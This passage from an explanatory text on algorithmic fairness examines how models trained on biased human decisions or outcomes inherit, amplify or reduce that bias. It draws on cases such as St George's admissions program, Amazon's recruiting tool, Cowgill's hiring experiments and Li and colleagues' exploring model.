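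Health spending shows the same problem on a large scale. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for their need. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Among patients whose scores were at the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

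The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check against costs would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had data on patients' health. Even a count of chronic conditions may be too low for people who rarely see a doctor, since somebody has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record.

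## How far models trained to copy decisions inherit their bias

Analysts estimate the observed rule to study it, but many organisations use such estimates to sort new applicants. They train a model on the human decision D, rather than on an outcome such as repayment, so that it predicts what their own staff would have decided. How much of the staff's bias reaches new applicants depends on whether the model's inputs include their group, whether group can be inferred from other features, and how the model's predictions are turned into decisions.

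### A program tuned to match its selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, had written a program to choose whom to interview, in order to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) quotes the findings of the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school. Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program until it gave similar results. To match their decisions more closely, he gave negative weights to women and to people who were not Caucasian.

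The application form did not ask about race. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, *British Medical Journal*) explained that the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average.

By 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 the program did all the initial selection. IEEE Spectrum reports the same figure as the share of cases in which program and panel agreed, but two sets of scores can be almost perfectly correlated without agreeing, for example if one is always ten points lower.

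Neither figure could have shown whether the program was fair. The Commission found that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Interviewing those 60 would change 3% of the decisions, or 6% if 60 other applicants lost their interviews. A program without the penalties would therefore have made the same decision as Franglen's for at least 94% of applicants. But about 70% of interviewed applicants received an offer, so if the 60 had done as well as the rest, they would have had about 42 offers a year.

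Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission in December 1986. The Commission published its report in February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, 1988). The school offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system, and the Commission also concluded that it replicated the selectors' discrimination. The tuning supports this, because penalties for sex and race should have made the program match the selectors' gradings less well if the selectors had ignored both. But a close overall match doesn't show that each penalty was the same size as the selectors' bias. The program also penalized every applicant in the affected groups, whereas some selectors may have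 been biased and others not.

Some later accounts, including Zuiderveen Borgesius's, describe the St George's admissions program as trained on old admission files. But according to the Commission, a person chose the weights, and other staff could read them. This made the discrimination unusually easy to prove. The school was not necessarily worse than others that relied on people. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, although Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little unless we know who applied.

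### Removing group from the data

An obvious remedy is to delete group from the records before training. This stops the model from using group directly, but other features may still reveal it. Suppose officers approve 60% of advantaged applicants and 40% of equally deserving disadvantaged ones. The two groups are the same size. Nine in ten advantaged applicants live in the north of the city, and nine in ten disadvantaged applicants live in the south. The approval rates by area are then:

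north: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

south: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 42%

A model given only the area will predict these rates. Its average prediction is 56.4% for the advantaged group and 43.6% for the disadvantaged group, so nearly 13 points of the original 20-point gap remain. Area is unrelated to merit in this example, and it helps predict the officers' decisions only because it helps predict group.

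Several weak clues can together identify a person's group as reliably as one strong clue. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company finding that 90% of people with a certain model of car, postcode and range of birth years have dark skin. Suppose each feature points to the right group 70% of the time, and the features' errors are independent. A majority vote of three such features is right 78% of the time, and a vote of 11 is right 92% of the time. Real features overlap, so combining them helps less than this, but a CV or a set of medical notes contains far more than 11.

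Deleting information about people's group does sometimes work. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed all mention of sex from the Boston triage records, the average difference between predictions for men and women almost disappeared. But to check whether it worked, a developer has to compare the model's predictions by group, which requires knowing each person's group. The Commission faced the same problem in 1988 and recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin so that schools could monitor whom they accepted.

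### What Amazon's tool learned from

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is probably the best-known example of a model that picked up a bias against women. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on interviews with five anonymous people familiar with the project. A team began building the tool in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that it was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

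Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but this did not rule out other forms of discrimination. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides being biased, the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

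The reporting leaves open whether the tool copied recruiters' decisions. Dastin writes that the models learned from patterns in CVs submitted over ten years, mostly by men, but does not name a training target. The target could have been whom recruiters hired, how well employees later did, or which terms were common on past CVs. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied for engineering jobs and recruiters hired 10% of each. A model trained to separate the hired from the rejected would have no basis for favouring men. A model that scored new CVs by their similarity to the old ones would favour men even though the recruiters had been even-handed. So although the case is good evidence that removing a few words does not remove a bias, it is weak evidence that the bias came from human decisions.

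### How a slight preference becomes a rule

A model can also be more biased than the people it copies. Suppose recruiters choose between pairs of candidates who differ only in group, and pick the candidate from the advantaged group 55% of the time. A model trained on these decisions can only use group to predict the choice. If it always outputs the more likely choice, it picks the candidate from the advantaged group 100% of the time.

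Training for accuracy rewards this. Always picking the advantaged candidate agrees with the recruiters in 55% of pairs. Picking the advantaged candidate in a random 55% of pairs would copy the recruiters' degree of bias exactly, but would agree with them less often:

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5%

A model trained to copy people's decisions drops the random part of their judgement. Goldberg's models of clinicians benefited from this consistency, but where candidates are otherwise equal, only the bias remains. A developer who compares two models on past decisions will choose the more biased one, because it matches those biased decisions more closely.

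The model favors the advantaged group less when it has better information about merit. If the two candidates are equally good in only a fifth of the pairs and merit clearly decides the rest, half of them for each group, the recruiters pick the advantaged candidate in 51% of all pairs and the model in 60%.

The invented bank shows how far this can go with realistic approval rates. Suppose the bank trains a model on its record and approves everyone with a predicted chance of approval above 50%. Only advantaged applicants with stronger files pass, at 64%. If it wants to make as many loans as before, it can instead approve the applicants with the highest predictions:

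| | Disadvantaged group approved | Advantaged group approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 27% | 50.5% | 23.5 points |
| Model, cut-off at 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Model, same number of loans as the officers | 0% | 77.5% | 77.5 points |

In the last row, disadvantaged applicants with stronger files miss out because the model predicts a 36% chance of approval for them and 37% for advantaged applicants with weaker files. A one-point difference in the officers' approval rates becomes a rule that ranks every advantaged applicant above every disadvantaged one.

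These examples treat the model as a perfect estimate of the observed rule, so the amplification comes from the cut-off, not from faulty training. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) supports this with a proof that when the features do not separate two classes well, even the best possible classifier can predict one class nearly every time, although that class is only slightly more common in the data. The proof depends on strong assumptions about how the data arise, but the pattern also appeared in real data that roughly fit those assumptions.

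Training can make a model more biased than the decisions it copies. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, using a simple image-recognition task in which they controlled the bias. Amplification was related to the model's accuracy, size and overconfidence and to the amount of training data, and it varied greatly during training. It occurred mainly when the group an image belonged to was easier to recognise than the class the model had to predict. Hiring may well be similar, since a first name often reveals a person's sex and nothing on a CV reveals ability so plainly. But Hall and colleagues studied artificial images, and *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) acknowledges that researchers still do not fully understand which settings lead to amplification.

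An organisation can avoid the effect of the cut-off by using predictions as probabilities, for instance by drawing lots among candidates with nearly equal scores, but this does not remove the recruiters' original bias.

### People who use a biased model

Organisations often have a person make the final decision, partly in the hope that people will correct the model. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which AI systems amplified biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with the systems then became more biased themselves. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to the systems' tendency to amplify bias and to the way people perceive AI. Participants often did not realise how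 much the AI had influenced them, which made them more susceptible to its influence.

The experiments concerned perception, emotion and social judgement, and a loan officer with a file and a professional reputation to protect might react differently. A screening experiment comes closer to an organisation's real decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for interview in 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so participants who were paying attention had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

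Participants first chose without any AI recommendation. They then did three more tasks with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Severe recommendations picked both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. These are the estimated chances that a participant favoured the white candidates:

| Recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
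|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, choices were close to even for high-status jobs. The 41% for low-status jobs did not differ significantly from the 54% with neutral recommendations. When the AI was moderately biased, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between the rate at which participants chose white candidates and the rate at which the AI recommended them. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor in quality or unimportant.

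The AI in this experiment was simulated. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on tests of real language models, and chose the severe bias to see how far people would follow the AI. No model was trained on the participants' decisions, and one trained on them would have had little racial bias to learn. The experiment shows how a model's bias can enter human decisions, which is the reverse of a model inheriting human bias. It may also overstate the effect on professional recruiters. The candidates were equally qualified by design, so participants never had to choose a weaker candidate to follow the AI, and they had little time to look for reasons to disagree.

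### Contaminated records

An organisation that records such choices will file them as human decisions. Suppose the bank's officers start to see recommendations from the model with the 50% cut-off. They follow the model in three cases out of ten and decide the others as before. Since the model recommends only advantaged applicants with stronger files, the record changes:

| | Before the model | After the model |
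|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, weaker file | 18% | 12.6% |
| Disadvantaged, stronger file | 36% | 25.2% |
| Advantaged, weaker file | 37% | 25.9% |
| Advantaged, stronger file | 64% | 74.8% |

The overall gap between the groups grows from 23.5 to about 31 points. If the bank trains its next model on these decisions, that model will start from a larger bias. The record also becomes harder to correct. Zhang and colleagues' method requires bias to work the same way on weaker and stronger files, but the current model's recommendations depend on file strength. Applied to the new record, their formula gives fair approval rates of 40% and 80% instead of 30% and 60%. It also implies that officers approved a negative share of undeserving advantaged applicants, which is impossible. An analyst who checked this would know that an assumption had failed, but she could not tell from the approval rates that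 the model was the cause.

She could find this out if the bank had logged what the model recommended and whether the officer saw it. The bank could also hide the recommendations in a random share of cases and use the officers' decisions in those cases as its baseline. That would work if officers went back to their old judgement whenever they couldn't see a recommendation. If they had absorbed the model's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did, it would affect those decisions too, and only records from before the model was introduced would show the officers' original rule.

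A record can also become biased without anyone's judgement changing. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of police who pay extra attention to an immigrant neighbourhood with average levels of crime. They record more crime there than elsewhere, the statistics then seem to justify sending more officers, and those officers record still more crime.

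### Recruiters and a recommender in Denmark

Few studies have measured human and model bias on the same real cases. Kaya and Bogers did so in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), using data on 58,765 vacancies from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a recommender listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look at the list before doing their own search, or skip it. They contacted an average of about 23 people per vacancy.

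Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which available women were selected by the rate for available men, so a ratio of 1 means parity and a lower figure means that men did better:

| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recommender alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – from the list itself | 0.791 |
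| – from their own search afterwards | 0.876 |

The figure for the recommender covers its top candidates for each vacancy, as many as the recruiters contacted. The recommender was further from parity than the recruiters, and recruiters who looked at its list came closest to parity. One would expect the opposite from the screening experiment, where people adopted the AI's bias.

Part of the explanation may be that recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the job. If they skipped it more often for construction jobs, for example, the comparison between the first and third rows would partly be a comparison between industries. It is safer to compare the third row with the recommender's ratio of 0.710, which covers exactly the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list. On those vacancies, the recruiters moved the selection towards parity.

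Parity is also a rough standard because the main ratio compares all women in the database with all men, whether or not they suit the job. Fewer women than men train as electricians, so a fair list for an electrician's job would contain few women. Kaya and Bogers compared men and women within 87 job categories, and recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate in about 85% of them. In the electrician category, the ratio was 0.59. Kaya and Bogers did not report whether the recommender was worse than the recruiters within each category.

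Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender may have learned a historical bias from the time when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs, which Jobindex hid in 2021. However, it was trained to predict the feedback candidates gave after a recruiter contacted them about a job, not the recruiters' choices themselves. The recruiters' bias could still have affected the training, because only candidates they contacted could give feedback. If they rarely contacted women about technical jobs, the recommender would have had few examples of women who welcomed such an approach. The bias could also reflect differences in the jobs men and women said they wanted. The study compares the results of human and automated selection but does not show that one inherited its bias from the other.

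### Separating inherited bias from other bias

A model can be biased against the same group as its training data without having learned that bias from the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, lists several ways discrimination can enter a system by accident. These include biased labels, an unsuitable target, an unrepresentative sample, features that describe one group less well, and proxies for group membership. If an employer defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, for example, the model will give lower scores to people who have to live far from work, even if every record of lateness is correct.

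The clearest way to isolate how much human decisions contribute to a model's bias is to train the same kind of model twice on the same people, changing only the labels. Suppose officers have a 6-point gap in approval between equally qualified groups, and a model trained on their decisions has a 12-point gap. A second model, trained on a trusted panel's decisions about the same applicants, still has a 5-point gap, even though the panel's decisions have none. Those 5 points can't have come from the officers. The officers' decisions added the other 7 points, which is close to their own 6-point gap rather than double it.

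Researchers who add the bias themselves can easily compare a model trained on biased decisions with one trained on the originals. Isley and colleagues had both the original admissions scores and the distorted ones, so they could attribute a change in the model to the distortion. Bias added this way may be simpler than real prejudice. In the student data from Lenders and Calders, the biased predictions came from people. Training one network on those predictions and another on the exam results would show how much bias the predictions add, though the estimate would be imprecise with only 856 students.

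Another approach is to compare a model before and after a stage of its training. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024) did this for models whose advice on moral dilemmas could flip with the wording of the question. It compared models with and without fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model for a particular use. The results suggested that the biases probably came from fine-tuning the models as chatbots, rather than directly from human writing. Human preferences can influence fine-tuning too, so this does not rule out a human source.

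Comparing decision-makers can also help show whether a model inherited its bias. If two officers see similar applicants and only one is biased, separate models trained on their decisions should differ in the same way. A bias caused by the model's design would appear in both models.

Jobindex may be able to test its recommender this way. It hid names and photographs from recruiters in September 2021, so it could train one version on feedback from people contacted before that date and another on feedback from those contacted afterwards. If the recruiters' reactions to names and photographs caused the bias, the second version should favour men less. The company would have to match the two periods for the kinds of jobs on offer, because a fall in construction vacancies could produce the same result.

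## When models trained on outcomes improve on biased selectors

An organisation that doesn't want a model to copy its recruiters can train it on outcomes, such as whether the people they chose passed the interview. The recruiters still influence the model, because outcomes exist only for people they selected. If they never interviewed anyone from one group, the record would contain no evidence that its members could succeed. But biased recruiters are inconsistent. They sometimes choose people they would normally reject, and the outcomes for those people can show that the recruiters have been missing good candidates.

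### A biased recruiter with random lapses

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, models a recruiter who has one interview slot and two candidates. One candidate belongs to a type that passes interviews with probability p₁, and the other to a type that passes with a lower probability, p₀. (These subscripts mark the better and weaker types, not the groups in S.) The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a personal benefit b from choosing the weaker type. A random shock η, from the weather or a football result, say, pushes the choice one way or the other. The recruiter picks the better candidate if

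r × p₁ + η > r × p₀ + b

Let q be the probability that this happens. Cowgill assumes q is at most 50%. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the personal benefit is worth 6, and the pass rates are 60% and 20%. The better candidate brings 4 more in expected reward, which is 2 less than the personal benefit, so the shock has to exceed 2. If shocks follow a bell curve, q is 16% with a standard deviation of 2 and 31% with a standard deviation of 4.

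The company's database shows only who received an offer. Someone who failed the interview and someone whom nobody interviewed both count as 0. The average in the database is therefore q × p₁ for the better type and (1 − q) × p₀ for the weaker type. An engineer trains a model to predict this average, and the company then always interviews the type with the higher prediction. That is the better type if

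q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

Moving the terms with q to one side gives q × (p₀ + p₁) > p₀, so the condition is

q > p₀/(p₀ + p₁)

The proofs of Cowgill's fourth and fifth propositions contain the same threshold. With pass rates of 60% and 20%, it is 20/80, or 25%. These are the results for 100 pairs of candidates:

| How often the recruiter picks the better candidate | Better type | Weaker type | Total passes, recruiter | Total passes, model |
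|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 interviewed | 100 interviewed, 20 pass | 20 | 20 |
| 20% of the time | 20 interviewed, 12 pass | 80 interviewed, 16 pass | 28 | 20 |
| 30% of the time | 30 interviewed, 18 pass | 70 interviewed, 14 pass | 32 | 60 |

In the first row, the model copies the recruiter exactly. In the second, it does worse than the recruiter, whose lapses were the best decisions in the record. In the third, the lapses produced enough successes to reverse the ranking. The noise can also come from differences between recruiters, if the company assigns applications to them at random. Cowgill suggests that experts may therefore be a poor source of training data, because they tend to be consistent and may be strongly biased towards their own specialism.

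The bias is much harder to correct when the two types pass at similar rates. With pass rates of 60% and 50%, the threshold is 50/110, or about 45%, so the recruiter would have to choose almost at random. A little noise is enough only when the pass rates differ greatly. A strong prejudice requires more noise because it lowers q.

If both types are equally good, the threshold is 50%, and training on results turns a slight preference into a rule, just as training on the recruiter's choices does. The model therefore gives the most help to people who are much better than those the recruiter preferred, and harms people who are just as good. At the invented bank, where equally strong files deserve equal treatment, the less favored applicants are usually just as good as the preferred ones.

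Some bias remains even above the threshold. In the last row of the table, the better type's average is 1.3 times the weaker type's, although its true pass rate is three times as high. Cowgill proves that this distortion disappears only if the recruiter chooses at random.

The threshold exists because the engineer counts candidates nobody interviewed as failures. A model trained only on interviewed candidates would estimate pass rates of 60% and 20% in both the second and third rows. Any amount of noise would then be enough, given unlimited data. This holds only if the lapses are random, as Cowgill's model also assumes. If recruiters interviewed members of the disfavoured group only when they sensed promise that the file left out, the group's pass rate would look too high.

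Interviewers may be biased as well. Suppose they fail a share δ of the better type's candidates who should have passed. Noise can then correct the recruiter's bias only if δ is below (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, which is 67% for pass rates of 60% and 20% but 17% for 60% and 50%. (One of Cowgill's propositions has a plus sign in place of the minus, which would put the limit above 100%. A later proposition has the minus.)

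Agreement with past decisions is again a poor measure of a model's value. With no noise, the model matches the recruiter on every pair. When q is 30%, it matches the recruiter on only 30% of pairs but nearly doubles the number of passes.

### Overriding screeners at random

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) tested such a model at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years to predict who received a job offer. The model used applicants' education, work history, skills and wording, but generally not their names or demographic data. As in the theory, everyone without an offer counted as a failure.

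Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, went straight to an interview, and the other half went to experienced human screeners as usual. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

The screeners chose about 50% of their half for interview. In the automatic half, about 80% were interviewed, and most of the rest had withdrawn. The difference represents applicants whom the model chose and the screeners would have rejected. With 400 applicants in each half, that would be about 120 extra interviews. About 37% of these applicants passed, which implies about 44 extra offers.

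They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer (about 15% according to the results section). Those who joined the company were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted per day. When Cowgill predicted interview results from both the model's scores and the screeners' ratings, the ratings did not improve the predictions.

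According to Cowgill, the gains came from non-traditional candidates, such as people without referrals, prior experience or degrees from elite colleges. The model also selected more women and racial minorities. Cowgill attributes this to noise in past screening, which usually rejected such people but let some through, leaving some evidence of how they performed. Although this is the most important claim for the theory, it is the least supported in the 2020 draft. The introduction states it, but the sections on differences between candidates and on the role of noise contain no results.

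Cowgill also warns against judging a model's effect by its weights. Suppose screeners take ten points off for inexperience and the model takes off four. The model penalises inexperienced applicants, but they do better under it than under the screeners.

### A model that seeks out unfamiliar applicants

A company that adopts such a model loses the lapses that made the model useful, because the model applies its ranking consistently. One solution is to build some experimentation into the model. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared models with and without experimentation, using 88,666 applications to a large American firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed.

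Their first model used supervised learning, which means that it predicted results from past examples. They trained it on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would get and accept a job if interviewed. They left out everyone else because counting rejected applicants as failures would confuse the recruiters' decisions with the applicants' quality. The exploring model started from the same predictions but added a bonus for uncertainty:

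score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

For example, suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 15% with an uncertainty of 8 points. Their scores are about 24 and 31, so the exploring model picks the second. The bonus is larger for people whose combination of features is rare in the data, and it shrinks as results for similar people come in.

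Li and colleagues then simulated both models on applications from January 2018 to April 2019, choosing as many people as the firm had actually interviewed:

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The supervised model more than halved their share of interviews relative to the recruiters, and the exploring model more than doubled it. Many of the people the two models chose never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated the models' hire rates by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants with similar records.

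That would overstate the models' success if recruiters had used hidden information to reject weak applicants. The firm assigned applications to screeners at random, and the people chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners had little useful hidden information. Li and colleagues also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener. The firm hired 8.5% of those to whom the exploring model gave above-median scores and 6.3% of the others. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. These gaps favour the models but could be due to chance, so the much larger gains in the table depend mainly on the reweighting.

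The supervised model's low figure for Black and Hispanic applicants probably reflects the outcomes of interviews. These applicants received about 9% of interviews but under 5% of jobs, so if their share of interviews was similar throughout the period, their chance of a job after an interview was about half that of other applicants. The model had race as an input and could use this difference directly. But the interviewers may have been biased, and hiring someone is as much a human judgement as interviewing them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a test of whether models can improve the firm's decisions by its own standard.

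Performance ratings were available for only 180 of the people hired. Those whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating, while the two models' scores were weakly or positively related to ratings. This is mild evidence that the models did not choose weaker candidates, although managers' ratings can be biased too.

Exploration would not correct interviewers' bias. It produces more interview results for people whom recruiters seldom chose, but if interviewers rate those people unfairly low, the model will measure that bias more precisely and act on it. Exploration also doesn't guarantee any group a share of interviews. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the exploring model detected a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants sooner than the supervised model did, but it also sharply reduced the number of applicants it chose from a minority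 group when that group's quality fell.

Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model lowered the Black and Hispanic share from 24% to 14%. This was still above the recruiters' figure, and the hire rate fell slightly. A supervised model with racial quotas had a hire rate of only about 10%. The researchers required it to meet its quotas within every 100 applicants, so it had to choose minority applicants even when few strong ones had applied.

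### Bail decisions, maths scores and recorded interviews

In bail cases, the judge who decides whether to release a defendant does not also decide whether that defendant later appears in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on released defendants in New York City to predict who would miss a court date. Detained defendants have no such outcome to observe, so the researchers started with the defendants released by lenient judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. The model picks ten more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90. The researchers then count the missed court dates among the remaining 80, whose outcomes are all known, and compare that number with the count for the strict judge's 80.

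In their simulations, the model's rule reduced crime, which they measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people. Alternatively, it reduced detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They found these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. Cowgill points out that randomly assigning cases to judges with different habits produces the kind of noise the theory requires. However, the standard here is the risk of missing court, and under Arnold and colleagues' definition, even accurate predictions with one cut-off for everyone can discriminate.

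Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, asked about 400 engineers to build models that predicted people's performance in mathematics, and randomly gave some of them biased data and others better data. They compared the predictions with the true scores of about 20,000 people. Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. Women, minorities and engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test did not build less biased models. Because the target was a test score, the experiment separates the effect of biased data from that of biased judgements about success. It does not compare the models with human selectors.

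In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised technology jobs in the United States and had both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool's developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. It therefore learned to predict human judgements rather than how well people later did at work, so the experiment is not a case of learning from outcomes.

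The tool nevertheless favoured different groups than the recruiters did. It scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men on average, while the recruiters scored men 0.11 above women. It scored under-represented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, 0.19 above everyone else, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 below. In shortlists based on the tool's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority candidates over 7 points higher. These differences do not show that the tool was less biased, because if men and women interviewed equally well, the tool was further from equal treatment than the recruiters were.

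Avery and colleagues checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job or role, moved out of unemployment or reached a senior position. This supports the tool's judgements, but other employers decided who got those jobs, and some may have used the same tool, which is common among the largest American companies.

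The tool's advantage may come partly from consistency, as it did for Goldberg's models of clinicians. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their impression of the first answer influenced how they scored later ones. Training on the ratings of several experts would average out some of these errors. The tool also read only transcripts, whereas the recruiters saw or heard the applicants, so a face or an accent was less likely to affect its scores.

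An employer that adopted the whole system might still end up with fewer women. 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, compared with 68% for a live online interview, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded one. A comparison of scores leaves out applicants who dropped out before scoring.

### Why the results differ

These systems had different targets and learned from different people:

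| System | Training target | People in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cowgill's hiring model | A job offer | All applicants, with those not interviewed counted as failures |
| Li and colleagues' two models | Getting and accepting a job after an interview | Interviewed applicants |
| Kleinberg and colleagues' bail model | A missed court date | Released defendants |
| The 400 engineers' models | Performance in mathematics | Biased or better samples |
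| The tool that Avery and colleagues tested | Experts' ratings | People whose interviews the experts rated |

The two résumé studies are the hardest to reconcile. In theory, the supervised model in Li and colleagues' study should have needed less noise than Cowgill's, because it did not count rejected applicants as failures. But it was trained on a few thousand interviews rather than Cowgill's several hundred thousand applications, so it had far fewer results for the kinds of people recruiters usually turned down. Its inputs also included each applicant's race, which Cowgill's generally did not.

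The comparisons differ too. Cowgill's experiment added interviews for people whom screeners would have rejected and took none away, so no group could lose interviews. Li and colleagues replaced the recruiters' whole list with one of the same length, so each applicant the model added displaced another. Some groups might also lose interviews if a company replaced its screeners completely with Cowgill's model.

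### Less biased than the officers, but not fair

The invented bank shows how much the choice of training target matters. Return to the account with both discrimination and favouritism, in which 30% of weaker files and 60% of stronger ones deserve a loan, and suppose that deserving applicants always repay and others never do. The bank trains three models on the same records and lets each make as many loans as the officers did:

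| Who decides | Disadvantaged group approved | Advantaged group approved |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 27% | 50.5% |
| Model trained on approvals | 0% | 77.5% |
| Model trained on repaid loans, with refusals counted as failures | 27.5% | 50% |
| Model trained on repayment among borrowers only | 77.5% | 0% |
| Ranking by the fair rates | 38.75% | 38.75% |

The second model's gap is slightly smaller than the officers' and far smaller than that of the model that copies their approvals. By this measure it is less biased than the officers, but its gap is still 22.5 points even though the groups are equally deserving. It also makes worse loans than the officers, with 60% of its borrowers expected to repay compared with 93% of theirs. The model uses only file strength and group, while the officers in this example could tell who deserved a loan from something the file leaves out.

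The third model reverses the bias. Officers approved only deserving people in the disadvantaged group, so every disadvantaged borrower in the records repaid. The model therefore predicts that all disadvantaged applicants will repay, when only 45% would. Hidden information creates this danger, and Li and colleagues tested for it. The screeners at the firm they studied seemed to have little hidden information, but a loan officer who meets the applicant may have a great deal.

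Cowgill argues that critics of hiring algorithms often compare them with perfection, when the realistic alternative is a biased and inconsistent person. This is a good argument for an employer who has to choose between a model and human screeners. If the model selects better people and treats groups more equally than the current screeners do, keeping the screeners because the model is imperfect would leave more people worse off.

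Improving on biased recruiters is a weaker argument for calling the model fair. A model can do so by finding outstanding people they overlooked, while shutting out others who are only as good as the people it picks. An applicant who is shut out might have had a 45% chance of an interview with the old recruiter and has none with the model. The average improvement gives her no reason to accept the decision. She can reasonably ask whether she deserved the interview, and answering that requires an estimate of D* for people like her, which a comparison with the recruiters does not provide.
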